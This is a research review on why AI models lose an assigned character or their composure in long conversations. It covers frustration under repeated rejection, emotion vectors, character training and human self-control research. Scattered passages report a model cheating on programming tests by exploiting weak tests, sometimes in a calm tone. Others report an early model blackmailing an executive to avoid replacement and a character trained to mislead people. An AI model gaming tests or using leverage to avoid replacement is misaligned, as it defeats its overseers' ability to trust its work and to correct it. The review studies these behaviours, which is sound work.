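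None of these models had been given a persona, so the voice that changed was the default assistant's. But one part of the study comes close to testing an instructed character under failure. To produce calm responses for later training, Soligo and colleagues began the prompt with lines such as "You're naturally calm and centered when working through problems" and ended each user rejection with some encouragement. In three-turn conversations, this lowered Gemma's average score from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of responses still scored 5 or more. That is a higher share than any model outside the two Google families produced without these additions. Because the instruction and the encouragement were used together, the result doesn't show how much of the drop came from the instruction alone.

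Training worked much better. The researchers took 280 pairs of responses to the same puzzles, one calm and one frustrated, and used direct preference optimisation to make the calm responses more likely and the frustrated ones less likely. Across all their tests, the share of Gemma's responses scoring 5 or more fell from 35% to 0.3%. The training used only number puzzles but also helped with other kinds of question, and Gemma did no worse on tests of mathematics and reasoning. Training on calm examples alone did not help, and it made Gemma's responses longer, which left more room for expressions of frustration.

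### Rejection or just being stuck

A model given an impossible puzzle is stuck even if no one complains. Soligo and colleagues changed what the model could see in the puzzle conversations to test whether being stuck or receiving complaints matters.

| Version of the conversation | Average frustration | Responses scoring 5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Rejections, with the model's earlier replies visible | Rose from 1.5 to 5.5 | About 80% |
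| Neutral messages, such as "Continue" or "Okay" | Flat at about 1.7 | Almost none |
| Rejections, with the model's earlier replies hidden | Rose from 1.7 to 3.4 | About 14% by the fifth turn |
| Rejections and earlier replies, all inside one user message | Reached 5.7 | 77% by the eighth turn |

Frustration didn't build when the messages were neutral, even though the puzzle was still impossible and the conversation had just as many turns. Soligo and colleagues conclude that negative feedback is the main driver of frustration and that being stuck is not enough to produce it.

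A rejection both expresses disapproval and indicates that the model's answer was wrong. A model that gives a wrong answer and receives "Okay" may have no indication that it failed. The neutral messages removed both the disapproval and the information, so the experiment doesn't show which of them caused the frustration.

Two transcripts from Anthropic suggest that information about failure can be enough to affect at least a model's internal state. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a case in which the model had to answer a simple question using a tool that runs commands, but the tool returned nothing. No user rejected its work. The model tried 847 times, including attempts to extract the output through file names, network ports and the system that looks up web addresses.

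Anthropic tracked emotion vectors, which are directions in the model's activations that correspond to emotion concepts. The "frustrated" vector peaked early, during the first failed commands. The "desperate" vector built up gradually and then fluctuated as the model tried stranger methods. The model also wrote code comments such as "This is getting desperate". Activity along the "sorry" vector rose towards the end, as the model drafted and redrafted an apology to the user.

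In the second transcript, the model was trying to prove an inequality that could not be proved as stated. The "desperate" vector rose while the model was stuck and dropped when it settled for a trivial case in which the free variables were zero. The model reworked this approach 56 times, and "desperate" spiked again when it briefly expressed doubt about it. "Hopeful" and "satisfied" were rising as it presented its final proof, which was wrong. The vectors seem to follow how well the attempt appears to be going in the text, whether or not it is actually going well.

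These transcripts don't contradict the results for Gemma as much as they seem to. An empty tool response signals failure to the model, as a rejection does, but "Okay" does not. Soligo and colleagues also scored the wording of replies over at most eight turns, whereas Anthropic measured activations over hundreds of attempts. And Anthropic chose its two transcripts as illustrations, so they show that this can happen but not how often. A fairer comparison would be to give Gemma the same puzzles with an automatic checker that reports each error in neutral terms.

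### Changing the emotion directly

"Desperate" may rise during failure without having any effect. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) tested this on an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, ran the stories back through it, and recorded the activation pattern typical of each emotion. They then gave the model programming tasks whose requirements no honest solution could meet, but whose tests it could pass by exploiting a weakness in them.

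The "desperate" pattern was weak on the first attempt, grew stronger after each failure, spiked when the model considered cheating and weakened once the cheat had passed the tests. Steering the model towards "desperate" made it cheat more often, and steering it towards "calm" made it cheat less, so these patterns influence behaviour.

The effect on the model's tone was less predictable. Steering away from "calm" increased cheating and produced outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." Steering towards "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the reasoning stayed composed and methodical. A developer who watches only for changes in tone would miss those cases.

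Steering can have large effects. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), which compares Anthropic's claims with what scientists know about emotions in living things, reports another of the experiments, in which an early version of the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Steering towards "desperate" and away from "calm" raised the blackmail rate from 22% to 72%, and steering the opposite way reduced it to 0%.

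Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, argues that the evidence about these vectors does not distinguish states that work like emotions from role-play, preferences or judgments about what is good and bad. One of the strongest points in favour of role-play is Anthropic's finding, as Williams reports it, that the model used the same representations for the assistant's emotions as for those of the user or a character in a story. When the "desperate" vector rises after many failed commands, the model may be representing what a person in that position would feel, because that helps it predict what such a person would write next. This could still change the model's behaviour, since the assistant is the character whose words it is predicting.

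### Dilution, imitation and emotion

These experiments suggest three explanations for why a model's character changes over a conversation. The instruction may lose influence as other text accumulates, the model may copy the tone of its own earlier replies, or repeated failure may activate something like an emotion.

Dilution can't explain why Lu and colleagues' default assistant drifted in some conversations but not others, because their models had no system prompt to dilute. It also can't explain Gemma's outbursts, since the conversations with neutral messages had as many turns and stayed calm. It may still reasonably explain part of why assigned characters faded, which happened even in interviews that kept asking the model about its role. Lu and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Kenneth Li and colleagues, which found that personas weaken within a few turns and attributed this to the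 model paying less attention to the system prompt. A direct test would put a long stretch of irrelevant text between the persona description and the question, with no earlier replies for the model to copy, and check whether the character still fades.

Imitation has better support, at least for frustration. Hiding Gemma's earlier replies cut the share of highly frustrated responses from about 80% to about 14%. But this also removed the record of its failed attempts, which may explain part of the drop. Replacing the earlier replies with calm versions of the same attempts would separate the two effects.

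In another test, Soligo and colleagues took extremely frustrated responses, cut off the last 200 tokens, paraphrased the rest and had several models continue from there. No model reliably calmed down. Even after its calming training, Gemma scored 5 or more for frustration in 38% of its continuations, although it almost never reached that level on its own. The training had taught Gemma to avoid becoming this frustrated, but did much less to help it recover once a response was already frustrated.

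But imitation can't cause the first slip out of character. An interview with Lestat begins in Lestat's voice, so a model that only copied its earlier replies would keep sounding like him. A request that calls for an assistant's answer could cause that slip, and imitation can then make further slips more likely.

The evidence for emotion-like states is the most direct, because steering changes the state itself and leaves the task alone. When steering towards "desperate" led the model to cheat, but its reasoning stayed calm, it can't have been copying emotional language from that reasoning. Soligo and colleagues also measured how strongly Gemma's middle layers favoured words for various emotions, and found that negative ones were already elevated shortly before the first emotional words appeared. After the calming training, the same text produced a much weaker response, which peaked at about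 0.5 standard deviations above normal, compared with 1.5 before. The text a model has read therefore doesn't fully determine this internal state, because training also affects it.

Emotion and imitation may still be parts of one process. Anthropic found that emotion vectors mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the text the model is currently writing, rather than a lasting mood. If so, the "desperate" vector grew stronger over 847 attempts because the model read a longer record of failure each time, not because the feeling built up as a person's despair might. This would also explain why hiding Gemma's replies helped so much, since it removed most of the record.

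### Could it just be uncertainty?

None of these studies reports the entropy of the models' answers, so none can rule out uncertainty as a cause. The conversations with neutral messages come closest to doing so. The puzzle was the same and the model presumably had no better idea of how to solve it, yet its frustration did not rise, so not knowing the answer is not enough to raise it. But rejection may make a model less certain, and that uncertainty could then contribute to an outburst.

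After users repeatedly rejected its answer to who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*, Gemma wrote that it was "incredibly frustrated" with itself for its errors. Gemma had already learned the answer to this easy question, so any doubt about Shakespeare must have come from the user. This looks more like an internal conflict between what the model has learned and what the user insists on than a lack of knowledge. In a similar test, Li and colleagues challenged Qwen3-32B's correct answers, and its reasoning often kept the right answer while its reply abandoned it.

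Steering holds the task constant, but adding a direction to a model's activations can also change how the model spreads its probabilities. Anthropic's summary doesn't report whether this happened, so steering is of limited help on this point.

Researchers could settle much of this with a small extension of Soligo and colleagues' method. After each rejection, they could sample the model's answer many times and calculate the entropy of the answers. On questions where the model keeps giving the same answer despite repeated objections, frustration should stay low if it follows entropy and rise if it follows the number of rejections. Running the same conversations with a pirate persona in the system prompt would show whether the model drops the pirate voice at the same point as it loses its composure.

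## Prompted character and trained character

Gemma's composure, which came from training, and Lestat's manner, which came from a prompt, both broke down in long conversations. Concluding that neither was "deeply held" would require a testable definition of that term.

Here it means that a character persists under pressure, returns after a disturbance, affects decisions as well as wording, and is easy for the model to maintain. A character can meet some of these criteria and fail others. For example, a model playing a cautious financial adviser might keep its sober tone through repeated insults but still recommend high-risk investments.

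### How character training works

*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the first open version of a method AI companies already used to train their assistants' characters. The method starts with a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter." A large model answers a set of prompts with the constitution in its system prompt, and a smaller model answers the same prompts without it. Direct preference optimisation, the technique that calmed Gemma, then trains the smaller model towards the large model's answers and away from its own.

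Next, the partly trained model wrote about itself. Maiya and colleagues collected 10,000 of these texts, including letters to an earlier self and encyclopaedia-style biographies. They added 2,000 conversations between two copies of the model and trained the model on the full set. They left the system prompt out of the training examples, so the model learned to write in character without being instructed to.

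A trained character of this kind begins as a prompted one, since the large model was only following instructions. Training moves the influence of those instructions from the prompt into the weights. In the toy calculation, a persona instruction has to outweigh the model's default habit at every choice, whereas training changes the habit.

The researchers gave small versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma eleven characters, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and secretly malicious ones.

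### Telling the model to stop acting

The researchers tested how firmly the models held these characters by having them answer 500 ordinary prompts, each with an added instruction such as "Ignore any notions of role-play". They used eight such instructions. A classifier, trained on answers without the added instructions, then predicted which of the eleven characters had written each answer. If the model had gone back to sounding like a generic assistant, the classifier's predictions would be poor.

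Characters set by a system prompt often disappeared. Steering held up well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. Character training did best on average across the three models.

This is good evidence that training changes a model's default character, which is what Maiya and colleagues set out to test. It is weaker evidence about resistance to pressure, because the added instruction means different things in the two cases. A model with a sarcastic system prompt is playing a role, so it has to drop the sarcasm to obey an instruction to stop playing roles. A model trained to be sarcastic can obey the same instruction and stay sarcastic, because it isn't playing a role. The test also involved no hard task, internal conflict or repeated rejection.

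Long conversations are a different kind of pressure, under which the type of training matters a great deal. In *OSPD*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to play characters from books, using the model as its own teacher. The teacher copy was given a character profile of about 2,000 tokens, and the student copy a summary of about 100. The student wrote a reply, the teacher computed probabilities for each token of that reply, and training moved the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

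As conversations grew from 10 to 60 turns, this model's score for consistency with its character fell from 88.2 to 83.0. The score of a model trained in the ordinary way, by imitating example dialogues, fell from 82.0 to 60.0. Both models had been trained on the character and also had the short summary in their prompts. Xu and colleagues think their model stayed more consistent because it had practised on its own conversations of up to 40 turns and learned to recover from the small slips in them, which a model can't practise by imitating flawless dialogues.

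### Returning after a lapse

Maiya and colleagues tested recovery more directly. The original model, before any character training, wrote the first reply in a conversation. The user then wrote "Tell me more", and a trained model had to respond in character even though the previous reply was in the default assistant's voice.

The scores below are F1 scores, which combine what share of a character's answers the classifier found with how often its guesses were right. A perfect score is 1.

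| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the large model only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Full character training | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

Full training nearly always brought the character back, and the self-written texts accounted for a good part of that recovery. The researchers didn't test prompted characters, so their results can't show that prompted characters recover less well. Prompted characters also have an advantage, because their description is still in the input and a developer can repeat it. But the test used a mild disturbance, a single out-of-character reply. Soligo and colleagues' calmed version of Gemma often failed to recover from a harsher one, a passage of extremely frustrated text.

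### Decisions

A prompt can change what a model chooses as well as how it sounds. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, compared the two routes on a trait that shows up in choices, namely a fixed degree of caution about money. The constitution defined it with a utility function, which gives the value of each amount x in dollars:

u(x) = −e^(−0.01x)

Under this function, each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. The value of a gamble is the sure sum that would be equally good:

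sure sum = −100 ln(average of e^(−0.01x))

For a coin flip that pays $100 or nothing, the average is ½ × e⁻¹ + ½ = 0.684, and the equivalent sure sum is about $38. An agent with this character should therefore take a certain $40 over the coin flip. The trait is more specific than "always play safe", because the agent should still take a 75% chance of $600 over a certain $5. That gamble is worth about $138 to it.

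All four models, two from Qwen and two from Gemma, readily followed the constitution when it was in the system prompt. The models were then trained to follow it without the prompt, on open-ended situations that included no menus with numerical odds. On a test made up of such menus, the Gemma models came close to matching their prompted versions, but the Qwen models improved much less.

The ranking changed when Dhoot and colleagues altered the format, for example by placing the choice within a larger task or replacing numerical odds with words such as "likely". The best character-trained version of each Qwen model made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, more often than the same model with the constitution in its prompt. These are the best of twelve versions, so the results somewhat overstate how well the method works. The larger Gemma model had learned to be cautious but not how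 cautious to be, and it was too cautious on every question that tested the exact threshold.

Influence on decisions therefore doesn't reliably separate trained character from prompted character. It depends on the model and on how the choice is presented.

### Beliefs

Characters also have beliefs, and a model can voice a character's beliefs without relying on them. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures, such as Darwin, who would have accepted claims now known to be false. One such claim was that a substance called the luminiferous aether carries light waves. After a model asserted a claim like this in character, the user replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The researchers also asked questions whose answers depended on the claim. They used a probe to measure how far the model's activations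 for the claim had shifted from those typical of false statements (0) towards those typical of true ones (1).

The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. The last row covers emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrowly harmful material, here bad medical advice, also makes it malicious in unrelated areas. The false claims made by the model trained this way included denials of historical atrocities.

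| Training | Defended the false claim | Reasoned from it | Shift towards "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating 300 in-character answers | 14.2% | 34.5% | 0.05 |
| Character training | 62.3% | 70.1% | 0.12 |
| Emergent misalignment | 56% | 82% | 0.28 |

With a system prompt, the model identified itself as the character every time, but it defended the character's false beliefs even less often than the model trained to imitate 300 answers. Sturgeon and colleagues found that models often withdrew a false claim while still speaking as the character. For example, a model could still sound like Darwin after abandoning his beliefs about physics.

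Part of the gain from character training comes from the model defending claims whether or not they fit its character. The character-trained model defended 13.5% of false claims that its character would have rejected, compared with 0.5% for the model trained to imitate answers. After subtracting those rates, the character-trained model is still well ahead, at about 49 points to 14. The probe results are less certain, because a probe trained to separate true from false statements may partly respond to how plausible a statement sounds.

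### The cost of staying in character

One way to measure the disadvantage of an assigned character is the slight rise in entropy that Asvin G. and Lindsey found under one. They tested eight personas, including the default assistant, and the rise was larger when Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote a text under one persona and read it under another. The pretrained version of the model showed a much weaker pattern, so most of the default assistant's advantage comes from post-training.

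They attribute the small rise in entropy to the model simulating someone other than itself. A simpler explanation is that a pirate has more ways to phrase a remark than an assistant does. Either way, more probability goes to alternatives, and some of those will be out of character.

The larger rise for mismatched personas may help explain why slips multiply. Asvin G. and Lindsey also found that models track how surprising the latest token was, and that this signal affects the entropy of what comes next. If a model playing a pirate has just written two sentences in the style of an encyclopaedia, that text doesn't match its persona, and its next choices should become less certain. Nobody has yet measured entropy immediately after a slip, or checked whether a model trained as a pirate has entropy as low as the default assistant's. That comparison would be a good test of whether the character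 had become the new default.

Giving a model a character can also make its work worse. Maiya and colleagues tested three characters and found that character training did little harm to general knowledge and reasoning, except in the malicious character, which was trained on a constitution with instructions to mislead people. The loving version of Llama scored 65.3% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 67.4% before training, which is well within the margin of error. Ji and colleagues found that assigning roles sharply reduced compliance with style rules, but no one has run the same test on character-trained models.

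A prompted character can also be less coherent. A judge model compared pairs of answers and picked the trained character's as more coherent than the prompted one's 89.2% of the time for Llama and 93.4% for Qwen, but only 56.5% for Gemma. The researchers had noticed that Gemma overacted less when prompted. All three are small models, and larger ones may also overact less.

*PerMix-RLVR* (2026) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers solve problems about equally well whatever persona the prompt assigns, but express the persona more weakly. A weak persona may therefore result from training that made the model less sensitive to personas.

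### Representing an approach without expressing it

A model's activations can contain information about how to respond that its replies don't show. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) studies this in personal advice. It uses "persona" to mean the approach of a single reply, such as comforting or challenging, not an assigned character. Human advisers on Reddit comforted constructively in 46.2% of replies. Three leading models from late 2025 did so in 91.3% to 99.8% of replies, whatever the problem.

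The researchers trained a probe on Olmo-3-7B-Instruct's activations just before it began to reply. The probe predicted whether a situation called for support, a challenge or practical help, as judged by what a human adviser had done. Averaged over the three approaches, the probe was right 65.4% of the time, while the model's replies took the right approach 30.8% of the time. Always offering support would have scored 33.3%. The probe identified 75% of the situations that called for a challenge, but the model's replies offered one in only 5% of them.

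A probe on the input embeddings, which represent the words before the model has processed them, already scored 59.9%. Most of the information was in the wording of the post, and the model's own processing may have added little, so the result doesn't establish that the model computed the right response but failed to produce it. Training gives better evidence of a gap between encoding and expression. The best method raised the replies' score to 44.9% while the probe's score stayed about the same, at 62.3%, so the replies could improve without the activations becoming any easier to read.

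In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) looked for where in a model a character begins to affect the text. They compared activations under prompts that called for a trait, such as humour or malice, with activations under neutral prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, the difference changed direction sharply at one attention layer and then stayed stable. Three attention heads in that layer contributed most of this difference for every trait, and steering only those heads brought the traits out. Llama-3.1-8B also had three such heads. The heads had little effect on facts or on following instructions.

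This suggests that a small part of a model can change its manner without changing its knowledge, which would explain how a model playing Darwin can keep his voice after it stops expressing his beliefs. The character may not be stored in those heads, though, because they may only pass on information computed in earlier layers.

Strong steering across the model's whole internal state made the text incoherent, and this happened sooner when the researchers amplified a trait than when they suppressed one. Scores on a knowledge test barely changed even when the text was incoherent, so a developer who checked only such scores would miss the damage.

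### Personas that go against expectations

A persona is harder for a model to keep when its traits don't usually go together. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (Chu, Pong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a climate activist who opposes phasing out coal because they worry about the electricity grid. The activist's background suggests that they would support the phase-out.

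Researchers built personas from real respondents to an American opinion survey and asked three small models to predict each person's answers. With only a prompt, the models were right 27.4% to 28.8% of the time on average. All three scored exactly 13.8% on politics, which suggests that each was giving the same stock answers whoever the persona was. Training a compact representation of each persona over several turns raised the averages to between 37.6% and 40.7%, though it didn't help Llama on religion. These averages combine expected and unexpected opinions, so they don't show how much worse the models did on the unexpected ones.

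The conversation can also contradict a persona. *I Know, but I Don't Know!* (Koo, Kim and Lim, 2026) tested cases where the system prompt described the user, for example as someone who likes playing with dolls, and the user then said the opposite. The published scores imply that ChatGPT followed the user about 82% of the time and the system prompt about 17%. Claude 3.5 followed each almost equally often. Following the user is reasonable here, since people know their own tastes, and the result may not apply to a persona that describes the model.

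The models nearly always settled on one side of the contradiction. Replies that avoided it or muddled the two versions made up less than 2.5% of the total in every setting. This tendency may carry over to personas, so a conflict over a persona needn't produce visible hesitation.

### Three readings of a persona

Researchers who accept all these results can still disagree about what a persona is.

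On one reading, a character is a performance by the default assistant, which reappears when the performance slips. This fits prompted characters, which fade towards the default, disappear when a user asks for the model's real identity, and withdraw their false beliefs under mild questioning. It fits character training less well, because if a model returns to its trained character when told to stop acting, that character has become the default. Pretrained models can also produce characters before they have a default assistant to perform them.

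Another reading treats the model as a simulator that can produce many characters, including the assistant. The assistant would then be just as much a role as a prompted pirate. But the default assistant has the lowest entropy, and its preferences can affect text in which it isn't speaking. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a probability problem and a plan to poison a city's water. When asked to continue the user's message, the model made the coin land on the harmless task 88% of the time and on the poisoning 1% of the time. The pretrained version typically gave each side about 50%. A simulator with no special tie to the assistant shouldn't favor the harmless task like this.

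Marks and colleagues at Anthropic defend a third reading, in which post-training selects the Assistant from the model's many characters and also refines it. Each training example is evidence about what kind of character would respond that way. If the Assistant writes insecure code without being asked, the best explanation is that it is careless or malicious, so the model becomes more malicious in other contexts too. If the user asked for insecure code, the same answer is merely obedient, and the model doesn't become more malicious elsewhere.

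*Story Imprinting* (2026) supports this idea with an experiment in which GPT-4.1 was trained on stories about one person helping another. When the person seeking help said they were confused, helpers from elite universities mentioned one animal, such as an otter, and helpers from other universities mentioned a different one. The assistant picked up more from the elite helpers, whom it presumably resembled more. In later conversations with a confused user, it mentioned their animal 49.6% of the time and the other helpers' animal 21.7% of the time.

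Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour their account explains. They set out several rivals:

- The model might have alien goals of its own and wear the Assistant as a mask.
- A simple mechanism might switch between characters to serve a goal that none of them has.
- Another humanlike character might be playing the Assistant, faithfully or not.
- The model might be writing a story that takes the Assistant somewhere its own traits would not.

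At the other extreme, the model only runs the character and has no goals of its own. They also expect that much more post-training could create goals that don't belong to any character, although post-training grew a great deal during 2025 and they didn't notice their account becoming less reliable.

The account is mainly about the Assistant, and it doesn't settle whether a prompted pirate replaces the Assistant or is the Assistant playing a pirate. If the default voice comes through when the persona breaks, that favours the view that the Assistant was playing the pirate. But sometimes no character is left. When the user's whole message was the placeholder "{prompt}", Claude Opus 4.5 replied with computer code, apparently because it treated the conversation as part of a program. Other models that were asked to repeat one word many times eventually produced text resembling their pretraining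 data.

A third possibility is that the model contradicts itself because it is still trying to portray the same character but doing it badly. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed it in its reasoning, answered that it was incorrect, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suspect that the model expected the Assistant both to say no to suspiciously easy questions and to be knowledgeable, and they compare it to an actor given inconsistent stage directions. Answer thrashing involves a similar conflict, between a memorised answer and sound arithmetic.

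### Whether breaking means shallow

A persona can break because it was weak or because the opposing influence was strong, and a single breakdown doesn't show which. Trained characters also break. Claude Opus 4.6 lost its composure over the triangle problem, although that composure came from training and held almost everywhere else. To compare prompted and trained character fairly, researchers would have to give one model a calm character by prompt and a copy of it the same character by training, then put both through the same rejections, but no published study has done this.

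A model's style can also change while its values stay the same. When Maiya and colleagues asked their trained versions of Llama where to buy steroids, the sarcastic one joked about the user becoming the next Arnold Schwarzenegger and the poetic one talked about rivers carving stone, but both declined to help, as the original model had. If the sarcastic model had slipped back into a plain refusal, only its style would have changed. A model can also behave worse without sounding different, as when Anthropic steered one towards desperation and it cheated in a calm tone.

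How often a trait appears is also a poor measure of its depth. The emergently misaligned Llama that Sturgeon and colleagues tested gave malicious answers to only 6% of open-ended questions, yet it defended false claims more than half the time and showed the largest internal shift of any model in the comparison. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed an owl-related trait through a series of models, each trained on the output of the one before. After the first model, the training data consisted only of numbers. The share of answers expressing the trait fell from 55.6% in the first generation to 21.1% in the tenth. A probe of the tenth generation's activations still detected the trait on every prompt, including those where it seldom or never appeared in the text.

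## Comparison with failures of human self-control

A call-centre worker whose manager insists on a cheerful tone may snap at the tenth angry caller of the day. The worker could be tired, distracted by typing up notes during the call, or slipping into language they use at home. Psychologists treat these as separate effects and test them with different experiments. The evidence is much stronger for some of these effects than for others, and only a few closely resemble what happens in a language model.

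### Ego depletion

The most famous of these effects is ego depletion, the idea that self-control draws on a limited supply, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. In *Ego Depletion*, Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues (1998) had some people eat radishes instead of the chocolates they would have preferred. These people later gave up on unsolvable puzzles sooner than people who hadn't had to resist anything. In another experiment, people who had suppressed their emotions later did worse at anagrams.

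Hundreds of similar studies followed. In *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016) say their earlier analysis of the published studies found an effect of d = 0.62, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. Another team corrected for bias from small studies, which tend to be published only when they find an effect, and estimated an effect close to zero.

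Researchers ran much larger experiments to try to settle the matter. In *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues, 2016), 23 laboratories ran the same short procedure. *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021) used tasks that specialists had picked as typical of the field. *Revisiting Ego Depletion* (Dang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) used a tiring task that lasted 30 to 40 minutes.

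The last column of the table converts d into the chance that a random person who has exerted self-control does worse than a random person who hasn't, assuming scores follow a bell curve. With no effect, the chance would be 50%.

| Evidence | Participants | d | Chance of doing worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published studies, analysed in 2010 | – | 0.62 | 67% |
| 23 laboratories, 2016 | 2,141 | 0.04 | 51% |
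| 36 laboratories, 2021 | 3,531 (2,461 analysed) | 0.06 | 52% |
| 14 samples, 2025 | 2,078 | 0.31 to 0.35 | 59% to 60% |

Defenders of the theory replied that the 2016 experiment never depleted anyone's self-control. In the original version of its task, people first get used to crossing out every letter "e" and then have to override that habit under more complicated rules. Dang (2016), in a commentary on *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, points out that the 23 laboratories used the complicated rules without building the habit, which left people little to override. Baumeister, in *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, argues more broadly that nearly all studies that failed to find the effect did so because they didn't tire people out.

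That defence is hard to refute unless researchers separately check whether people were tired. Vohs and her co-authors did, and found that the demanding tasks felt much harder to participants than the easy versions but left them only slightly more fatigued (3.29 versus 2.89 on a seven-point scale). So Baumeister may be right that short tasks don't tire people much. If so, the many published studies that used short tasks are also in doubt.

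One of the demanding tasks in the 2021 study was a style rule. Sixteen laboratories had people write about a recent trip for five minutes, and told half of them to avoid any word containing the letters A or N. The laboratories excluded 83 people for using the forbidden letters, roughly a tenth of those who had to follow the rule. The rest then estimated things like the number of seeds in a watermelon, and did no worse than people who had written freely (d = 0.01). In the other 20 laboratories, people who had followed complicated rules for crossing out letters gave up on a set of tracing puzzles about 27 seconds sooner than the comparison group, out of nearly 17 minutes.

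Baumeister complains that the editor of what seems to be this study made its authors bury a successful analysis in an online supplement. But the published abstract reports that analysis, which excluded nobody and found a statistically significant effect of d = 0.08, hardly larger than the 0.06 in the main analysis. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, consider the study inconclusive. However, the study does provide some evidence against a moderate effect, since the data were 4.4 times as likely if there was no effect as if the effect was around 0.30.

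The 2025 result from Dang and colleagues is much stronger, and even Inzlicht, a prominent critic, accepts it. In *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, he says they have found ordinary mental fatigue, which makes people less willing to exert themselves, not unable to. Baumeister also now calls ego depletion a kind of fatigue. *Self-control and limited willpower*, a 2024 review, describes a revised theory in which people conserve their energy before it runs out, and Baumeister says that a good enough incentive can restore a depleted person's performance. Inzlicht and Baumeister still disagree about the older studies, whose claims Inzlicht thinks all need to be tested again from scratch.

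A language model has almost nothing that corresponds to this fatigue. For a given context, it spends a fixed amount of computation on each token, and nothing wears out. The same input gives the same probabilities however many users the model has already answered. The input does change within a conversation, and a long record of failure can make a model sound exhausted, as Gemma did. But Gemma became just as frustrated when Soligo and colleagues put the whole history of attempts and rejections into a single user message, whereas a person who reads about someone else's failures doesn't get as tired as the person who lived through them.

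Performance recovers in loosely similar ways in people and models. An incentive can restore a tired person's self-control, and repeating a rule just before the answer made Qwen3-32B follow it more often, so at least some of the ability remained in both cases. But the causes differ, because an incentive changes what a person thinks is worth the effort, while a reminder adds text that influences the next token.

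### Doing two things at once

Even a rested person can lose self-control when another task takes up attention. Shiv and Fedorikhin (1999), in *Heart and Mind in Conflict*, asked 165 students to memorise a number and remember it while walking to another room. On the way, the students stopped at a cart and chose between chocolate cake and fruit salad. When the cart held real snacks, 63% of those remembering a seven-digit number chose cake, compared with 41% of those remembering a two-digit number. When it held only photographs, 42% of those remembering seven digits chose cake.

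Shiv and Fedorikhin think that the desire for cake arises automatically, whereas remembering that fruit is healthier takes spare attention. This fits what the students wrote afterwards about their choice. Those who had to remember seven digits reported about 2.3 thoughts on average, and the others about 3.4.

The experiment was small. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 41 students, and the data are consistent with a true difference of about 1 to 43 percentage points. No one seems to have attempted a replication as large as those for ego depletion, and other effects of mental load have been hard to reproduce. Kessler and Meier (2014) found that load had a large effect on charitable giving, then failed to reproduce it with the same procedure and the same pool of participants. Load probably does shift some choices, but the estimate of 22 points is too imprecise to rely on.

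Memory load changed which snack the students took but hardly affected their opinion of the cake, at least once they no longer had to remember the number. After reciting it, they rated how wise and healthy each snack was, from 1 to 7. Those who had held seven digits in memory gave the real cake 3.06, and those who had held two gave it 3.24. The groups also reported about the same desire for it.

This behaviour resembles Mittal's finding that adding arithmetic to a writing task made models break style rules, but the mechanism is different. Seven digits take up much of what a person can hold in mind at once, while a model's prompt stays fully available however many tasks it contains. A rule competes with the rest of the text for the model's attention, but nobody has shown that this competition causes the model to break the rule.

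Switching off a model's reasoning may match the cake experiment better, because it takes away the opportunity to deliberate. Without reasoning, Qwen3-32B abandoned correct answers under pressure much more often. But reasoning step by step made most models worse at following style rules, which does not follow from Shiv and Fedorikhin's theory.

### Competing responses

In the triangle problem, Claude Opus 4.6 had two answers available and kept writing the wrong one, though nothing distracted it. The classic test of such a conflict in people comes from John Ridley Stroop's *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions* (1935). Stroop had people name the ink colours of 100 printed colour words, such as "red" printed in blue. This took them 110 seconds on average, compared with 63 seconds for plain coloured squares. The effect is one of the most reliable in psychology. Adults have practised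 reading so much that they read the word whether they want to or not.

Botvinick, Braver and colleagues proposed an influential explanation of how people cope, in *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control* (2001). In their model, a region of the brain called the anterior cingulate cortex detects when incompatible responses are active together, and other regions then increase control. For two responses, the amount of conflict is proportional to

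a₁ × a₂ × w

where a₁ and a₂ are the activations of the two responses and w is how strongly they inhibit each other. Suppose w is 1. If both activations are 0.9, the conflict is 0.81, and if both are 0.1, it is only 0.01. The responses are tied in both cases, but only the former is much of a conflict. Entropy doesn't make this distinction, because a model's output probabilities always add up to 1, which hides how strong the competitors were to begin with.

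People often do better on a conflicting item straight after another one. Under the theory, this is because the earlier conflict has already raised control. Mayr, Awh and Laurey challenged this explanation in 2003 by finding that the benefit disappeared in one such task once they left out exact repetitions. Some of the benefit may come from remembering the last item, and researchers still argue about how much remains after accounting for memory.

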